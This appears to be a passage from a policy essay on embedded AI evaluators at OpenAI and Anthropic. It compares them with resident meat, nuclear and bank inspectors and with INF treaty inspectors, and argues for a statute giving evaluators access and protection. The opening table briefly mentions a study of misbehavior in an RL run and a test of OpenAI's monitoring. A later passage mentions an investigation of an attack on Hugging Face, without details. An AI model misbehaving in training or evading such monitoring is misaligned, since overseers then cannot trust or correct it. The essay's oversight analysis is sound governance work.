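| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a test of its monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks there, starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish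 results about such models. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The evaluators also have limited contact with employees. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages (NPR, 2026, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen these relationships and that the industry did not yet have standards for embedded evaluation.

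Neither company has said that evaluators must report to a government. Officials can read the public reports. An agency with subpoena power could also demand an evaluator's notes despite a confidentiality agreement, but it would first have to know there was something to ask for.

### Four older arrangements

In older arrangements, inspectors' access rested on a statute or a treaty. The table compares four of them.

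| Inspectors | Legal basis | Access | Who pays | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat inspectors, since 1906 | Federal Meat Inspection Act | Every part of the plant, day or night | Mostly taxpayers; plants pay for overtime | The plant cannot lawfully sell its meat |
| Nuclear resident inspectors, since 1978 | Atomic Energy Act and the plant's license | The same as regular plant employees | Mostly plant operators, through fees | Fines or loss of the license |
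| Examiners in large banks | Banking statutes and the bank's charter | All the bank's affairs | Mostly banks, through fees | Orders, fines or, in the end, loss of the charter |
| Soviet inspectors in Magna, Utah, 1988 to 2001 | INF Treaty, with the company's cooperation | The plant's exits and perimeter | The two governments | The United States could be in breach of the treaty |

Congress passed the 1906 meat law after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing houses. Inspectors examine every carcass, and meat without their mark cannot be sold. They rarely need a court order to get in, because a plant that refuses them entry has to stop operating. An early version of the law would have charged the packers for inspection, but Congress decided to pay for it from the Treasury.

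The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at plants in 1978 and expanded the program after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Its rules entitle resident inspectors to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Altman promised similar access, but the NRC can enforce its rules. Operators must also provide free office space, and their staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming.

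Regulators station examiners permanently at large banks under a general power to examine banks as often as they think necessary, though no statute requires them to do so. Federal law also lets a bank show examiners its lawyers' advice without losing legal privilege over it in later lawsuits. A similar rule for AI evaluators would remove one of Anthropic's reasons for withholding documents from METR.

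The plant in Magna belonged to Hercules, a private company that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned that missile and let up to 30 Soviet inspectors watch the plant for 13 years. (American inspectors did the same at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk.) The Soviet inspectors could check vehicles leaving the plant that were large enough to carry a banned missile stage. They did not go into the production buildings, where Hercules continued to make other rocket motors.

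The treaty bound the United States, not Hercules. But Hercules relied on Pentagon contracts and cooperated, so no court had to decide whether the government could have forced it to admit the inspectors. A frontier developer that earned most of its money from consumers might be less willing to cooperate.

Magna is a useful precedent for counting chips, which have to enter a data center through a door, but it is much less useful for checking models, because a developer can send model weights out over a network.

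### What resident inspectors miss

Resident inspectors can miss even a serious danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed for the purpose, still held in the reactor's high-pressure water.

The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant while the acid was causing this damage. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the inspectors knew of several warning signs, such as rust clogging the filters of radiation monitors, but did not recognize what they meant. The operator had also given the NRC false information about the condition of the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

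In late 2001, NRC managers considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but they let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general found that they allowed the delay largely to save the operator money. So even if a more alert resident inspector had found the rust, the NRC might not have shut the reactor down in time.

State inspectors working at a Boar's Head meat plant in Virginia on the federal government's behalf recorded 69 violations in the year before August 2024, including mold and insects. The plant stayed open until after the start of a listeria outbreak that was linked to its products and killed ten people.

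Bank examiners have had a different problem. In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked the finance professor David Beim to review what its supervisors had done wrong before the financial crisis. Beim found that they deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." (*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it is supposed to control.)

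Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, said the New York Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. But she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and excerpts that journalists published in 2014 showed colleagues reluctant to press the bank.

These are well-known failures, so they are weak evidence of how often resident inspectors succeed. A success, such as persuading a plant to replace a valve, does not make the news. No study appears to isolate the effect of stationing inspectors on site permanently, but some come close.

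In 1983, a federal regulator moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff refused to go. Kandrac and Schlusche found that examinations then fell sharply, and that the savings and loan associations the office oversaw took more risks and failed more often. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela found that banks also took on more debt and risk after a federal regulator closed a field office near them. Both results suggest that nearby, frequent supervision restrains companies.

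Evidence also suggests that inspectors become less vigilant at sites they know. Short, Toffel and Hugill examined thousands of audits of factories that supply global brands and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Some of those factories may have improved, but the researchers took account of earlier audits.

### Rotation and money

Agencies usually rotate inspectors to keep them from becoming too familiar with the companies they oversee. An NRC resident inspector may normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years, and the lead examiner at a large national bank usually moves after about five. Since 2005, senior examiners have also had to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently supervised.

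Rotation would be harder in AI. Only a handful of developers train frontier models, so an evaluator who leaves one will probably move to a competitor and bring knowledge of the first company's methods. Reuters reports that developers have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR already has roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it would be hard to replace at either because so few organizations can do this work. A government agency could manage rotation better by assigning resident inspectors to other duties for a year between competing companies.

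Who pays an inspector may matter more than how long the posting lasts. In Gujarat, India, polluting factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In an experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they audited polluted less.

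OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce for its pilot, although it covers Transluce's computing costs. Anthropic was discussing pilots in which nonprofits would also use their own money to test its models, according to Tom's Guide. Self-funding protects the nonprofits' independence but makes them rely on donors. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks makes its role look like contract work, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

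Even unpaid evaluators depend on the company for access. When the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the evaluators had pointed out gaps. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Bank examiners did not face this risk, because their access did not depend on the bank's invitation.

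### What a statute would have to add

A slaughterhouse that expels its inspectors has to stop selling meat, but OpenAI could expel Transluce and continue to sell ChatGPT. Transluce might be able to sue for breach of contract, but it is working without a fee and would have trouble proving a financial loss. A developer can also wait for an agreement to expire. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

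Congress could give evaluators the same legal status as nuclear inspectors by making access a condition of a license to train the largest models. If courts treated licensed training as a closely regulated industry, evaluators would not need a warrant for each inspection. The license would also let the government penalize a company without closing it, by suspending permission for one training run.

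A public agency should choose and pay the resident inspectors, and recover the cost from developers through a fee. The inspectors could be federal employees, or staff of nonprofits such as METR working under contract to the agency. The nonprofit staff would probably count as government agents under the Fourth Amendment, so the statute would have to limit what they could examine.

The agency could post at least two resident inspectors to each developer for staggered three-year terms, so that one always knew the company well. A developer could object to a candidate on security grounds or over a conflict of interest, but the agency would decide. OpenAI now makes that decision itself. The law should also keep the posts filled between major releases, when a developer may be training its next model.

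Residents should report urgent dangers to the agency the same day and send it an unredacted report every quarter. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly and clear ways to escalate concerns. The reports to the agency should cover models a developer uses only internally. Residents should also be free to pass on what employees tell them, and the developer could add its reply.

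**Protection from removal.** Only the agency should be able to recall a resident inspector, and employees who talk to inspectors need protection too. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees over their handling of sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

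Federal law prohibits nuclear operators from punishing workers who report safety problems to the NRC. California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not appear to protect those who report such risks to a private evaluator.

**Confidentiality.** Federal employees who leak trade secrets face up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs. Congress would need to extend that penalty to contractors. Residents, like treaty inspectors, should have to wait before joining a competing developer. Banking law's rule on privileged documents is also worth copying. The agency, not the developer, should decide what to remove from the public version of a report, and the developer or the resident should be able to ask a judge to review that decision.
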